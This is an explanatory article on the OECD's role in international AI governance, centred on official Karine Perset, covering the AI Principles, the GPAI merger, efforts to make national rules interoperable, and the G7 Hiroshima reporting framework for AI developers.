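# Karine Perset on the OECD's place in international AI governance

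## Who is Karine Perset, and what does the OECD do on AI?

Karine Perset is deputy head of the AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD collects statistics, compares national policies and drafts common standards on subjects from tax to education, and it has worked on artificial intelligence since 2016. In May 2019 its members adopted the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding recommendation on trustworthy AI and the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. Perset works on AI as a member of the OECD's staff and often speaks publicly about how the organisation's efforts fit with the work of other international bodies.

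### Her posts

According to the OECD's profile *Karine Perset*, she oversees OECD.AI, a public website of national AI policies, data and tools, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. She also oversees the network of experts that serves both, and a forum on emerging technologies. She is Franco-American and has spent nearly two decades on technology policy at the OECD, according to TIME's *Karine Perset* (2026), a profile for the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

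Perset was also an adviser to the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. States use the committee to advise ICANN. According to an older OECD speaker page, also titled *Karine Perset*, she was counsellor to the OECD's director for science, technology and industry before she took the ICANN post, and she then took charge of the OECD's AI unit.

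Perset's title differs from source to source because it changed. In 2021 the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology-assessment institute, introduced her as administrator of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory in *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*. The Paris Peace Forum's *Karine Perset* lists her as head of the AI Unit and of OECD.AI at the November 2023 forum. The unit was then part of a division for digital economy policy. By the GPAI summit of December 2024, AI had its own division, and the OECD's *Karine Laurence Perset* lists her as its acting head. SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025) gives her the same title in April 2025, and she still held it in September 2025, when Kevin Werbach interviewed her for The Road to Accountable AI's *Karine Perset* (2025). TIME called her deputy head in August 2026, as does the current OECD profile.

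### How the OECD decides

Twenty countries signed the founding treaty in Paris on 14 December 1960. Membership has since grown to 38, and the OECD has opened accession talks with eight more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand. China, India and Russia are not members.

The treaty, the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), gives all authority to a Council on which every member sits. Each member has one vote, and the Council acts by mutual agreement, so a single vote against can block a proposal. A member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text then applies only to the others. Members who disagree usually abstain, according to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003), an article on the organisation's tax work.

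The Council's two main instruments are decisions and recommendations. Decisions are legally binding on every member that did not abstain, and the Council seldom uses them. Recommendations are not legally binding. The AI Principles are contained in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the notes to that text, the Secretariat describes a recommendation as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to implement it. *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* gives a weaker reading, in which members only have to examine whether the recommended measures suit them. On either reading, a government that adheres to the AI Principles and then ignores them has broken no law. The text contains no complaints procedure or penalty, but it requires a committee of government delegates to report to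 the Council on implementation within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that.

### The AI Principles

The OECD drafted its AI Principles in about a year. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their output into a draft in March, and the Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. The OECD then had 36 members, and AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that six other countries signed up the same day: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. TIME credits Perset with overseeing the Principles, which is a fair description of the staff work, but delegates negotiated the text and ministers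 adopted it.

The first half of the OECD text has five values, which apply to companies and other organisations that build or run AI systems as well as to governments:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

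The second half recommends five things to governments alone, which are to invest in AI research and development, foster an inclusive ecosystem for AI (data, computing power and ways of sharing knowledge), shape an "enabling" and "interoperable" policy environment, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and co-operate internationally. The text also defines several terms, of which "AI system" is the most influential.

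Most of this is general, and much of it is hedged. Governments should co-operate across borders to promote interoperable governance, and mechanisms should exist to override a misbehaving system, but both only "as appropriate". Companies should explain the sources of their data "where feasible and useful". Such phrases make it easier for dozens of governments to accept one text, but also make it hard to show that any government has failed to follow it.

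The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that generative AI falls under it. On 3 May 2024 it added language on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and called for ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. It also moved the passages on risk management and traceability (keeping records of data and decisions so that others can check them) into the accountability principle. Because there were now so many more national AI policies, it stressed that jurisdictions need to work together on interoperable rules. Before the 2024 revision, the committee responsible for the Principles reviewed them and found them to be a significant and useful reference for national policymaking. Because the committee was assessing its own work, this finding carries less weight than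 an outside evaluation would.

### What an official can say

Perset belongs to the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff. The OECD Convention forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, so she does not speak for France or the United States. She cannot speak for the 38 members together either, because only the Council can commit them. She can report what the members have agreed, present the Secretariat's evidence, and argue for something they have not yet accepted, as long as nobody thinks they have already agreed to it.

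The staff rules also limit what Perset can say, though less visibly. The OECD's *Staff Regulations* include a chapter on "tact and discretion", and its *Ethics and integrity* commits officials to impartiality, confidentiality and protecting the organisation's reputation. An official bound by these rules will rarely name a member government as an obstacle. Perset's silence on a particular country's policy therefore doesn't imply that she approves of it.

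OECD publications differ in authority too. The Council agreed to the articles of the Recommendation but not to the explanatory pages that precede them, and a notice inside the cover warns that those pages may not reflect members' official views. The same applies to the Secretariat's reports and to posts on the OECD's blog *The AI Wonk*, where a disclaimer attributes all opinions to the authors alone.

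Perset's own words can closely follow the agreed text. She told TIME that accountability is the principle that is growing in importance, and that those responsible must answer not only for a system's performance but also for whether it "respects everything the other principles set out". This is almost a paraphrase of the Recommendation, under which those who build and run AI should answer for its proper functioning and for respect of the other principles. She then added that "the more capable and autonomous these systems become, the more rests on that", a plausible judgement of her own that does not appear in the Recommendation.

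### OECD.AI and the merger with GPAI

The OECD launched OECD.AI in February 2020, together with an informal network of experts, to help countries apply the Principles. The core of the site is a database of national strategies, laws and programmes. By May 2023 governments had reported over 1,000 initiatives from more than 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. The database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contact points submit entries and OECD analysts edit them, so the database is a good record of what governments say they are doing. It is much less useful for judging whether the policies work, or whether a government would have adopted them without the Principles.

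The site has since added a tracker of AI incidents and hazards, an index of countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation, and companies' reports under a voluntary G7 code of conduct.

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI in June 2020 as a separate partnership of governments and experts, with the OECD hosting its secretariat. At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, the two organisations announced that they were "joining forces" (OECD, 2024). The merger proposal was intended to reduce costs and duplication. Under the proposal, a single secretariat would sit at the OECD and operate under its rules of procedure, and every GPAI country would have equal standing whether or not it belonged to the OECD.

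India, Senegal and Serbia have the same say as France over GPAI's work programme and the admission of new members. But GPAI's work is based on the AI Principles, which only the OECD Council can amend, and none of the three has a seat on the Council.

According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country that wants to join GPAI must now adhere to the Principles, show an active record on responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate qualified experts, and pay €20,000 a year. The existing members must then agree by consensus. GPAI (2026) welcomed its newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, at its ministerial meeting in New Delhi that February.

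### Three counts, and "46 governments"

The OECD, the Principles and GPAI each have a different set of countries behind them, and the totals are close enough to confuse.

| Group | Countries | Of these, outside the OECD | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 38 | none | 2026 |
| Adherents to the AI Principles | 48, plus the EU | 10 | June 2025 |
| GPAI members | 46, plus the EU | 8 | February 2026 |

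The figure for adherents comes from IGF (2025), the programme of the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum. It matches the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025), which counted ten adherents from outside the OECD. Older documents have lower totals. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counted 38 members and eight others as of December 2023. That total of 46 is the same as GPAI's, but the two lists differ. The OECD's list included Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine, which are not in GPAI, and left out India, Senegal and Serbia, which were in GPAI when it merged with the OECD seven months later.

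When TIME asked Perset about the work of agreeing on definitions, such as what counts as an AI hazard, she said that most of it is "getting 46 governments to understand the same thing the same way". She most likely meant the members of GPAI, which had 46 in August 2026. On this account, the hard part of the job comes before any rule is made, because two governments can both promise to report AI hazards but mean different things by the term.

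She also conceded that the agreed definitions "aren't perfect", adding, in TIME's paraphrase, that they are the only ones that exist at present. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because EU law and a Council of Europe treaty also define an AI system, though in words close to the OECD's. It is easier to defend as a claim about how many governments support a definition.

### The bodies around the OECD

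Perset's statements about the OECD's place refer repeatedly to five other forums. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU also taking part. Its commitments are political, including the code of conduct for AI developers that came out of its Hiroshima Process in 2023. The G20 includes large economies from outside the OECD, such as China, India and Russia, along with the EU and the African Union. Its declarations are not legally binding, and neither are the AI principles it drew from the OECD's in June 2019. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI was a panel of experts who served in a personal capacity until their final report in September 2024, and its recommendations did not bind governments. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 European states. Its Framework Convention on AI binds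 the countries that ratify it, and non-European countries can join. The Council of Europe's treaty list includes the United States and Uruguay as signatories. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023, have no fixed membership. The host government decides whom to invite, and those who sign the closing declaration take on no legal obligation.

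## Why does she want national AI rules to be interoperable?

A company can build an AI system in one country and sell it in fifty, each with its own laws. Perset expects governments to keep regulating AI in different ways, but she wants their rules to be interoperable. Interoperable rules share terms and have comparable requirements, so the work a company does to comply with one country's rules also helps it comply with another's. When rules are fragmented, definitions, risk classes and reporting duties differ so much that the company has to start its compliance work again in each country.

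### From "slowly" to "urgent"

In 2021, three years before the EU adopted its AI Act, Perset told the Rathenau Instituut that "we should move slowly" in regulating a technology like AI. She said overly strict rules can hold back inventions that would make AI safer, such as tools for detecting bias. She preferred experiments that a government could evaluate, change and then expand or abandon. Canada already had a tool for assessing the impact of algorithms on citizens, and Japan had guidelines on making AI explainable. She saw both as useful sources of ideas, but thought it was too early to call anything best practice.

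She already wanted governments to agree on how risky different systems are. Software that predicts when a factory machine needs maintenance raises different issues from a video recommender for children. She said a voluntary code might be enough for low risks, while higher risks call for clear disclosure and compliance mechanisms.

Her tone had changed by 6 December 2022, when she spoke at the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. In the slides for that talk, Perset's *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (2022), she called it "urgent" to make AI safeguards interoperable and wrote that the window of opportunity "is now". She also warned against both over- and under-regulation. A likely reason for the new urgency is that governments had begun to write laws. Several of the drafts she later listed, from Brazil, Canada and the EU, date from 2021 and 2022. The boom in generative AI probably doesn't explain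 the change, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before the talk and it does not appear in the slides.

The two positions are compatible, because a government can take its time over binding duties and still settle its terms early, when they are easy to change. Perset did not say this herself, but it is the most natural way to read the statements together.

In April 2024, Perset and Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, presented slides that listed legal complexity and "high implementation costs for businesses" under the heading of fragmentation (Sheehan and Perset, 2024, *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD*). They described interoperability as a way to give certainty to policymakers, users and companies.

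Her September 2025 podcast with Kevin Werbach added a safety reason. According to the summary published by The Road to Accountable AI, AI systems in many sectors run on common algorithms and so share risks, and countries without aligned safeguards may repeat one another's mistakes. This is the programme's wording, not hers.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed during the test. In 2026, Perset and Anna Pietikäinen warned in the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* that without international coordination, firms may go "jurisdiction hopping" in search of the most permissive regime.

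Sandboxes are the kind of experiment she recommended in 2021, so she still favours trying out rules before fixing them. She also still believes that no single model suits everyone. Sheehan (2025) stated the limits of the OECD's ambition most clearly in *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, delivered in March 2025, which gives the aim as "compatibility between legal frameworks" rather than full harmonisation.

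### What counts as an AI system

Two laws on AI are hard to compare if they cover different things. In the same speech, Sheehan also argued that technical standards could make fragmentation worse if they aren't based on agreed concepts.

OECD countries began work on a definition in 2018. They defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about. The Council adopted the current wording in November 2023, and Perset helped write the OECD (2023) post that explained the changes. The table below gives the definition in order, with explanations based on a later OECD post, *What is AI?*

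| Words of the definition | What they cover |
|---|---|
| "a machine-based system that" | The whole system, which may combine several models |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a programmer writes in, as in a game-playing program, and goals that a system picks up from its training data, as a language model does |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Building the model as well as running it. Input can be data, hand-written rules or a user's prompt |
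| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "Content", added in 2023, takes in generated text and images |
| "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on a road or in a factory, and effects that stay on a screen |
| "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | How far a system acts without people, and whether it goes on changing once in use, like speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice |

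The 2019 version described the objectives as "human-defined". Countries dropped that phrase because a system can develop its own sub-goals, and its engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in the training data. Adaptiveness matters to regulators because a system may pass a safety check on the day of its release and then change so much that the result no longer holds.

Perset's 2022 slides illustrate the older definition with credit scoring, an example that also fits the new one. The system takes in data on an applicant, their past loans and similar borrowers. A model turns the data into a score and a recommendation, which influences whether the bank lends. Bankers may be more or less involved in that decision.

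The definition is broad on purpose. According to the OECD post, no clear line separates AI from other software, and governments may need further criteria when they apply the definition to a particular problem. The post also leaves liability and regulatory choices to each jurisdiction. Two countries could therefore adopt the same definition and still differ on whether to ban a system.

### Incidents and risk management

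Shared terms are also supposed to help governments learn from AI failures in other countries. If a medical AI system fails in Brazil, for example, a regulator in Korea should be able to recognise the same fault from the incident report. In December 2022, Perset's slides still listed basic questions about reporting as open: what counts as an incident, who should report it and to whom, and whether reporting should be voluntary. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. According to Sheehan, it uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, and all GPAI countries have approved it. The framework is meant to keep reports consistent as laws such as the EU AI Act make reporting compulsory.

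Cross-border tests can find faults in AI systems before anyone is hurt. The OECD post on sandboxes describes a Singaporean pilot in which 16 specialist testers checked the AI applications of 17 organisations from nine countries. One chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote to it in Mandarin.

No one has to use the OECD's common format, however. In July 2026, seventeen months after the OECD published it, governments, companies and researchers discussed interoperability in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue, a UN forum on AI governance open to all member states. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said there was still no shared infrastructure for reporting incidents, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session. Separate monitors track failures voluntarily,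 the adviser said, and nothing guarantees that a lesson learned in one country will reach regulators in another. Costa Rica, an OECD member that co-chaired the session, asked for shared terminology and interoperable incident reporting before the next Dialogue in 2027.

The OECD has also compared existing frameworks for managing AI risk, which different bodies had written using different terms. It sorted their contents into four steps: defining the system and its context, assessing the risks, treating them, and governing the process throughout by monitoring it and deciding who is responsible. Celine Caira, an OECD analyst, told a policy network of the Internet Governance Forum that the main frameworks broadly followed these steps, and that most of the differences were in the "govern" step (Caira, 2023, *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*).

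The broad match is encouraging but not very surprising, since it is hard to manage any risk without identifying it, measuring it and acting on it. The differences matter more. The "govern" step includes records, oversight and responsibility, which a law is likely to prescribe in detail.

### One word, two duties

Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring system like the one in Perset's slides, and has to satisfy both the EU AI Act and a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Both require transparency, but Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT services company with clients around the world, told the United Nations session that the company could not use the same work for both because they define the term differently. He said transparency means the model has to be explainable under the ISO's definition, and providing evidence, including system logs, under the EU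 Act. His description simplifies the Act, which deals with logging and transparency in separate articles.

For the ISO standard, the company would need to show why an applicant with a certain income and loan history received a low score. For the EU, according to Ahmed, it would need records of what the system did and when. Meeting one requirement would not necessarily meet the other. Some of the paperwork, such as the description of the system and its data, would probably carry over, but the company would have to compare the requirements one by one to find out how much.

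Infosys had tried to automate that comparison with an AI model and found it harder than expected. Ahmed said a general mapping is easy to get, but a useful one has to go two or three levels deeper, to individual controls (specific measures, such as keeping a particular log). In Ahmed's view, a shared taxonomy alone was "not going to cut it". Companies need a detailed public map of controls that everyone can build on. The OECD's four steps are far more general than that.

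Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, reported better results from another comparison. Japan has been working with South-East Asian countries, particularly Singapore, to match the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct with the framework for advanced AI from ASEAN, the regional association. Iida told the same United Nations session that they had found some gaps, most of them explained by social or cultural differences, but many more similarities.

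Iida gave no counts, and Japan, which launched the Hiroshima Process, has an interest in its success. Both frameworks are voluntary, so a company that doesn't satisfy both breaks no law. Ahmed's example better shows what happens when a binding law is involved.

### Would shared terms change the law?

One objection is that governments disagree about what to control, not just about terms. The Emirati adviser told the United Nations session that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk" AI. The EU sorts systems largely by use, the United States relies on sectoral and voluntary approaches, and some other countries require companies to register algorithms or label content. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one place and lightly regulated in another. A glossary would make these differences easier to see but would not remove them.

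Governments had also built little on the shared terms by October 2025. That month, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) noted in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* that the EU and the US state of Colorado had separate risk categories. They found no agreements between jurisdictions to recognise each other's certificates, and no official tool for translating one set of requirements into another.

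The same four writers have given the fullest reply to the objection in a longer study, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI rules with the standards for shipping containers. Countries disagree about speed limits, which side of the road to drive on and what a container may hold, but trade works as long as no country insists on a container that won't fit other countries' ships and railways. In the same way, the writers argued, national AI laws can differ if companies can carry their models and proof of compliance from one jurisdiction to another.

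The comparison is helpful up to a point, though its inventors admit that shipping is simpler. A container standard leaves the contents to national law, whereas AI rules are mostly about the contents. The EU's own system, which the study also describes, is a closer model. A company that meets the official European standards for AI is presumed to comply with the AI Act in all 27 member states. But those states share one law. Between the EU and Japan, or the EU and Colorado, a regulator would have to decide to accept test results from abroad. It could hardly do so if the two sides meant different things by "AI system" or "incident", so the OECD's definitions are a necessary start, but the regulator would still have to decide whether to accept the results.

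### Would the loosest rules win?

Common rules might also be only as strict as the least demanding government will accept. The Emirati adviser warned the United Nations session that a single standard could produce a "lowest common denominator outcome". Mutual recognition has a similar risk, because a company could seek approval in the country where it is easiest to get and then use it everywhere else.

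Perset wants national AI rules to be interoperable because she is concerned about jurisdiction hopping, which she blames on a lack of coordination. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, similarly told the same session that fragmentation lets developers move to places with weaker oversight. Faveri and colleagues include preventing "regulatory venue shopping" in their definition of regulatory interoperability.

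This answer is stronger for some kinds of rule than for others. A company that wants European customers has to obey the AI Act wherever its offices are, so moving abroad gains it little. It has more freedom to choose where to test a product, and Perset and Pietikäinen were writing about testing. None of these sources names a company that has moved.

Interoperability protects a country with stricter rules on selling AI only if recognition of other countries' rules comes with a minimum standard. Perset and two colleagues came close to this idea in the OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action* (February 2026). They wrote that voluntary frameworks could complement national policies and encourage convergence "where it matters most for safety and rights". They did not say what the minimum should be or who would enforce it.

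Some officials would prefer identical rules, at least for the basics. Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the authority that supervises the EU institutions' use of AI, told the United Nations session that flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York, and he wanted basic safety and ethical rules for AI that apply worldwide. Faveri and colleagues call consistency imposed from above "naïve at best", because governments will always fit AI rules to their own security, economic and ethical priorities. This is a fair description of current politics, but it is less persuasive as an argument against Cervera Navas's proposal, which was only for a short list of common safety rules.

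### The cost of complying twice

Almost everyone in this debate says fragmentation is expensive, but few estimate the cost. Perset and Sheehan put no figure on the "high implementation costs" in their 2024 slides, and Ahmed gave none for Infosys. In 2025 Sheehan noted that only 8% of firms in OECD countries had adopted AI in 2023, and argued that wider use would require fewer regulatory inconsistencies between countries. But the 8% figure predates the AI Act, so it is weak evidence that conflicting AI laws are holding firms back.

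The reasoning behind the claim is sound enough. According to Faveri and colleagues, interoperable rules would let a developer build one consistent system and run one set of checks on it. They add that fragmentation favours large firms, which can afford to build different versions for different legal environments. Much of the cost of learning a new regime doesn't depend on how many customers a company has, so fragmentation probably does hurt small firms more.

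The people making the argument have a stake in it. Business at OECD, which represents companies' views to the organisation, wants "risk-based, proportionate and interoperable" rules. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the study by Faveri and colleagues, one of whom spent eleven years at Google. They declare no conflict of interest, and their point about large firms is unflattering to the funder. The Montreal centre that published the study also supports the work of GPAI, so it is predisposed to favour the OECD's approach.

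Testing the claim would require counting the hours spent making one product comply with a second regime, before and after a detailed map of controls exists. Even a large saving in hours would not show that the public was safer. A member of the UN's scientific panel on AI told the United Nations session that the panel had documented 40 governance models and ethical guidelines. The member said that the companies developing the systems are the only ones who test these, and they rarely do.

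## What does the OECD do for the G7, the G20 and the AI summits?

The OECD's AI Principles reached several large non-member countries through the G20, which adopted its own version in June 2019. In a 2020 podcast interview for Emerj's *The Principles of AI Governance*, Perset called the G20's decision "very important". She saw it as the start of a global "policy and ethical benchmark" because of the G20 countries' geographic spread and economic role.

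Argentina and Brazil had already adhered to the OECD text in May. The G20 added China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China and Russia have not since adhered to the OECD text or joined GPAI.

The G20 governments agreed to less than the OECD's members did. In the opening line of its non-binding text, the G20 "supports" the five values but only "takes note" of the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without agreeing to them. One of these recommendations covers international co-operation and calls for global standards for interoperable AI. China, India and Russia therefore backed transparency and accountability as values, but did not commit through the G20 to the kind of co-operation Perset wants. The G20 text also has no procedure for reviewing whether governments apply it.

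### From a code to a questionnaire

The G7 has asked the OECD for more specific help. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to hold talks on generative AI in co-operation with the OECD and GPAI. The OECD asked the seven governments what opportunities and risks they saw in the technology and published a report on their answers that September. On 30 October the leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people to recognise AI-generated content.

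In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to identify ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire under the supervision of a G7 working group, with advice from companies, academics and civil society. That summer, 20 organisations in ten countries tested it, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The finished reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

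The 2025 version had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies described how they find and evaluate risks, how they manage those risks and secure their systems, what they publish about the systems, and who is responsible internally when something goes wrong. A developer might explain, for example, how its staff attack their own model to look for weaknesses (red teaming). The other sections covered labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and work that benefits society more widely.

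The company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Staff may ask for supporting information in private, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The G7 had asked for a way to monitor the code, and the resulting framework is a public record of companies' reports about themselves.

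A company that never reports faces no penalty. The OECD may remove a participant from the page that displays participants' names and logos if it goes more than a year without reporting again, gave inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report. Because OECD staff do not check the content of reports, a customer, journalist or regulator would probably have to notice a discrepancy first.

Participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the AI Principles, which rules out Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026; HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), the rule also excludes organisations from 13 of the 57 countries in the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, a wider set of governments that support the G7's work. Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates are among the 13.

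### The first 25 reports

In its 2026 submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, the OECD describes the first round as "25 reports by 9 organisations". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the OECD's own list has 25 reports from 25 organisations in nine countries. The table below counts them by country, next to the 31 reports that the OECD published together in October 2026 under a revised questionnaire.

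| Country | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the G7 | 5 | 4 |

Japan, which started the Hiroshima Process, supplied the most reports in 2025. France went from none to nine in the year it held the G7 presidency. Companies seem more likely to report when their own government is promoting the exercise, although Italy's presidency in 2024 had no such effect. Among the large American developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds and Meta in neither.

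Perset and Fialho Esposito wrote the OECD's analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), which covered 20 organisations. It came out in September 2025, before the last five reports arrived between October and December, although some later OECD pages describe it as an analysis of all 25.

According to a summary of the OECD study *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to have more advanced ways of evaluating risk and gave more attention to effects on society as a whole. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few outside the biggest firms used technical markers such as watermarks. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts, where the public cannot see it. Organisations commonly had contact with academics and governments, but less often with civil society.

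Several companies said that writing the report had helped them internally, because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. Researchers heard the same when they interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants for *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post on the OECD's blog. Many of the companies valued this co-ordination as much as the published report. The benefit is plausible, but an outsider cannot confirm it by reading the reports.

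### Can anyone use the reports?

Bogen and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, published the fullest outside assessment of the framework in January 2026. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. They called the framework a significant advance but found the reports general and hard to verify.

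Suppose a hospital wanted to use the reports to choose between two AI suppliers. One report might be nine pages long and the other 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with information on specific models, and one focused on models. The hospital would rarely find an error rate or a test score, and often couldn't tell whether a supplier already used a safeguard or only planned to.

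The questions were partly to blame, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without explaining how. On privacy, companies tended to say they had a policy but gave little detail on, for example, how they obscure personal information in training data. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and referred readers to their own policy documents. Links are a poor basis for comparison over time because the company can change or delete the page.

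Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations that had sat on the task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half had submitted a report. About half of the people surveyed had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, so the wider AI community may know it even less well.

The study has ties to companies that took part. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all fund Brookings, and one of the writers had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. If those ties affected the criticism, they probably softened it.

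### The OECD's reply

Audrey Plonk, deputy director of the OECD directorate that includes Perset's division, responded the next day at the study's launch. According to the transcript, Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), she thought voluntary procedures were so important because she doubted that governments would reach a global consensus on AI governance. She was pleased with 25 reports in under a year, said 17 more were in preparation, and promised a lighter version for small companies and for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems rather than build them.

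When the analysis of the first round came out, Sheehan argued in the OECD (2025) press release that voluntary reporting gives companies common reference points, spreads good practice and can "reduce regulatory fragmentation".

Both arguments support having a voluntary framework, but they don't justify leaving the answers unchecked, because audits can be voluntary too. A better defence of leaving them unchecked is that stricter checks would drive participants away. When researchers presented a draft scoring system in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected that rankings would discourage companies from taking part. But an auditor could confirm that a company runs the tests it describes without scoring or ranking it. Bogen and colleagues made an even more modest proposal, that companies state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has reviewed and what the auditor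 found.

Sheehan's point about fragmentation also depends on what governments do with the reports. The OECD warns participants that a report does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so no regulator has to accept one. Plonk told the Brookings audience that the "holy grail" would be for governments to write the framework into their own policies instead of creating new voluntary schemes. She said Japan had done a little of this. The framework now mainly offers companies a common set of questions, but it would provide the interoperability Perset argues for if more governments wrote it into their policies.

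### The 2026 revision

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The new questionnaire separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also links to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, where a company can identify the tools it uses. According to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers.

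These changes deal with part of the Brookings criticism. Tick-boxes make it possible to count how many organisations report a practice, and the new questions on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) have already produced some useful numbers. According to the OECD's December 2026 blog post *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying their agents' risks.

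Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This gap is worrying because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once it has access to a company's email or payments, and a test of the model alone may miss that. The finding is more informative than most from the first round because it shows where reported practice is lacking. It still relies on the companies' own descriptions, and the Secretariat still checks only eligibility, completeness and links.

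The revision has broadened participation, though less than the launch suggested. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to report under version 2.0. By late November fewer than half of them appeared on the OECD's list, and Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, was among those missing. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not published a second report, although more than a year had passed since their first. The nine included Amazon and SoftBank, which had both pledged in May. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. It has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

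### At the AI summits

The OECD's role in the AI summits is harder to define, because each host government sets its own agenda and much of the activity takes place around the main meeting. The G7, for example, published its code of conduct two days before the first summit opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The OECD, the UN, the EU and 30 countries nominated members of the panel that advised the report's writers, so the OECD had a say in one of the summit's main products but did not control its conclusions.

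In the Seoul Declaration from the May 2024 AI summit, ten countries and the EU welcomed the OECD's AI Principles, which its Council had revised less than three weeks earlier. They also acknowledged the Hiroshima Process Friends Group.

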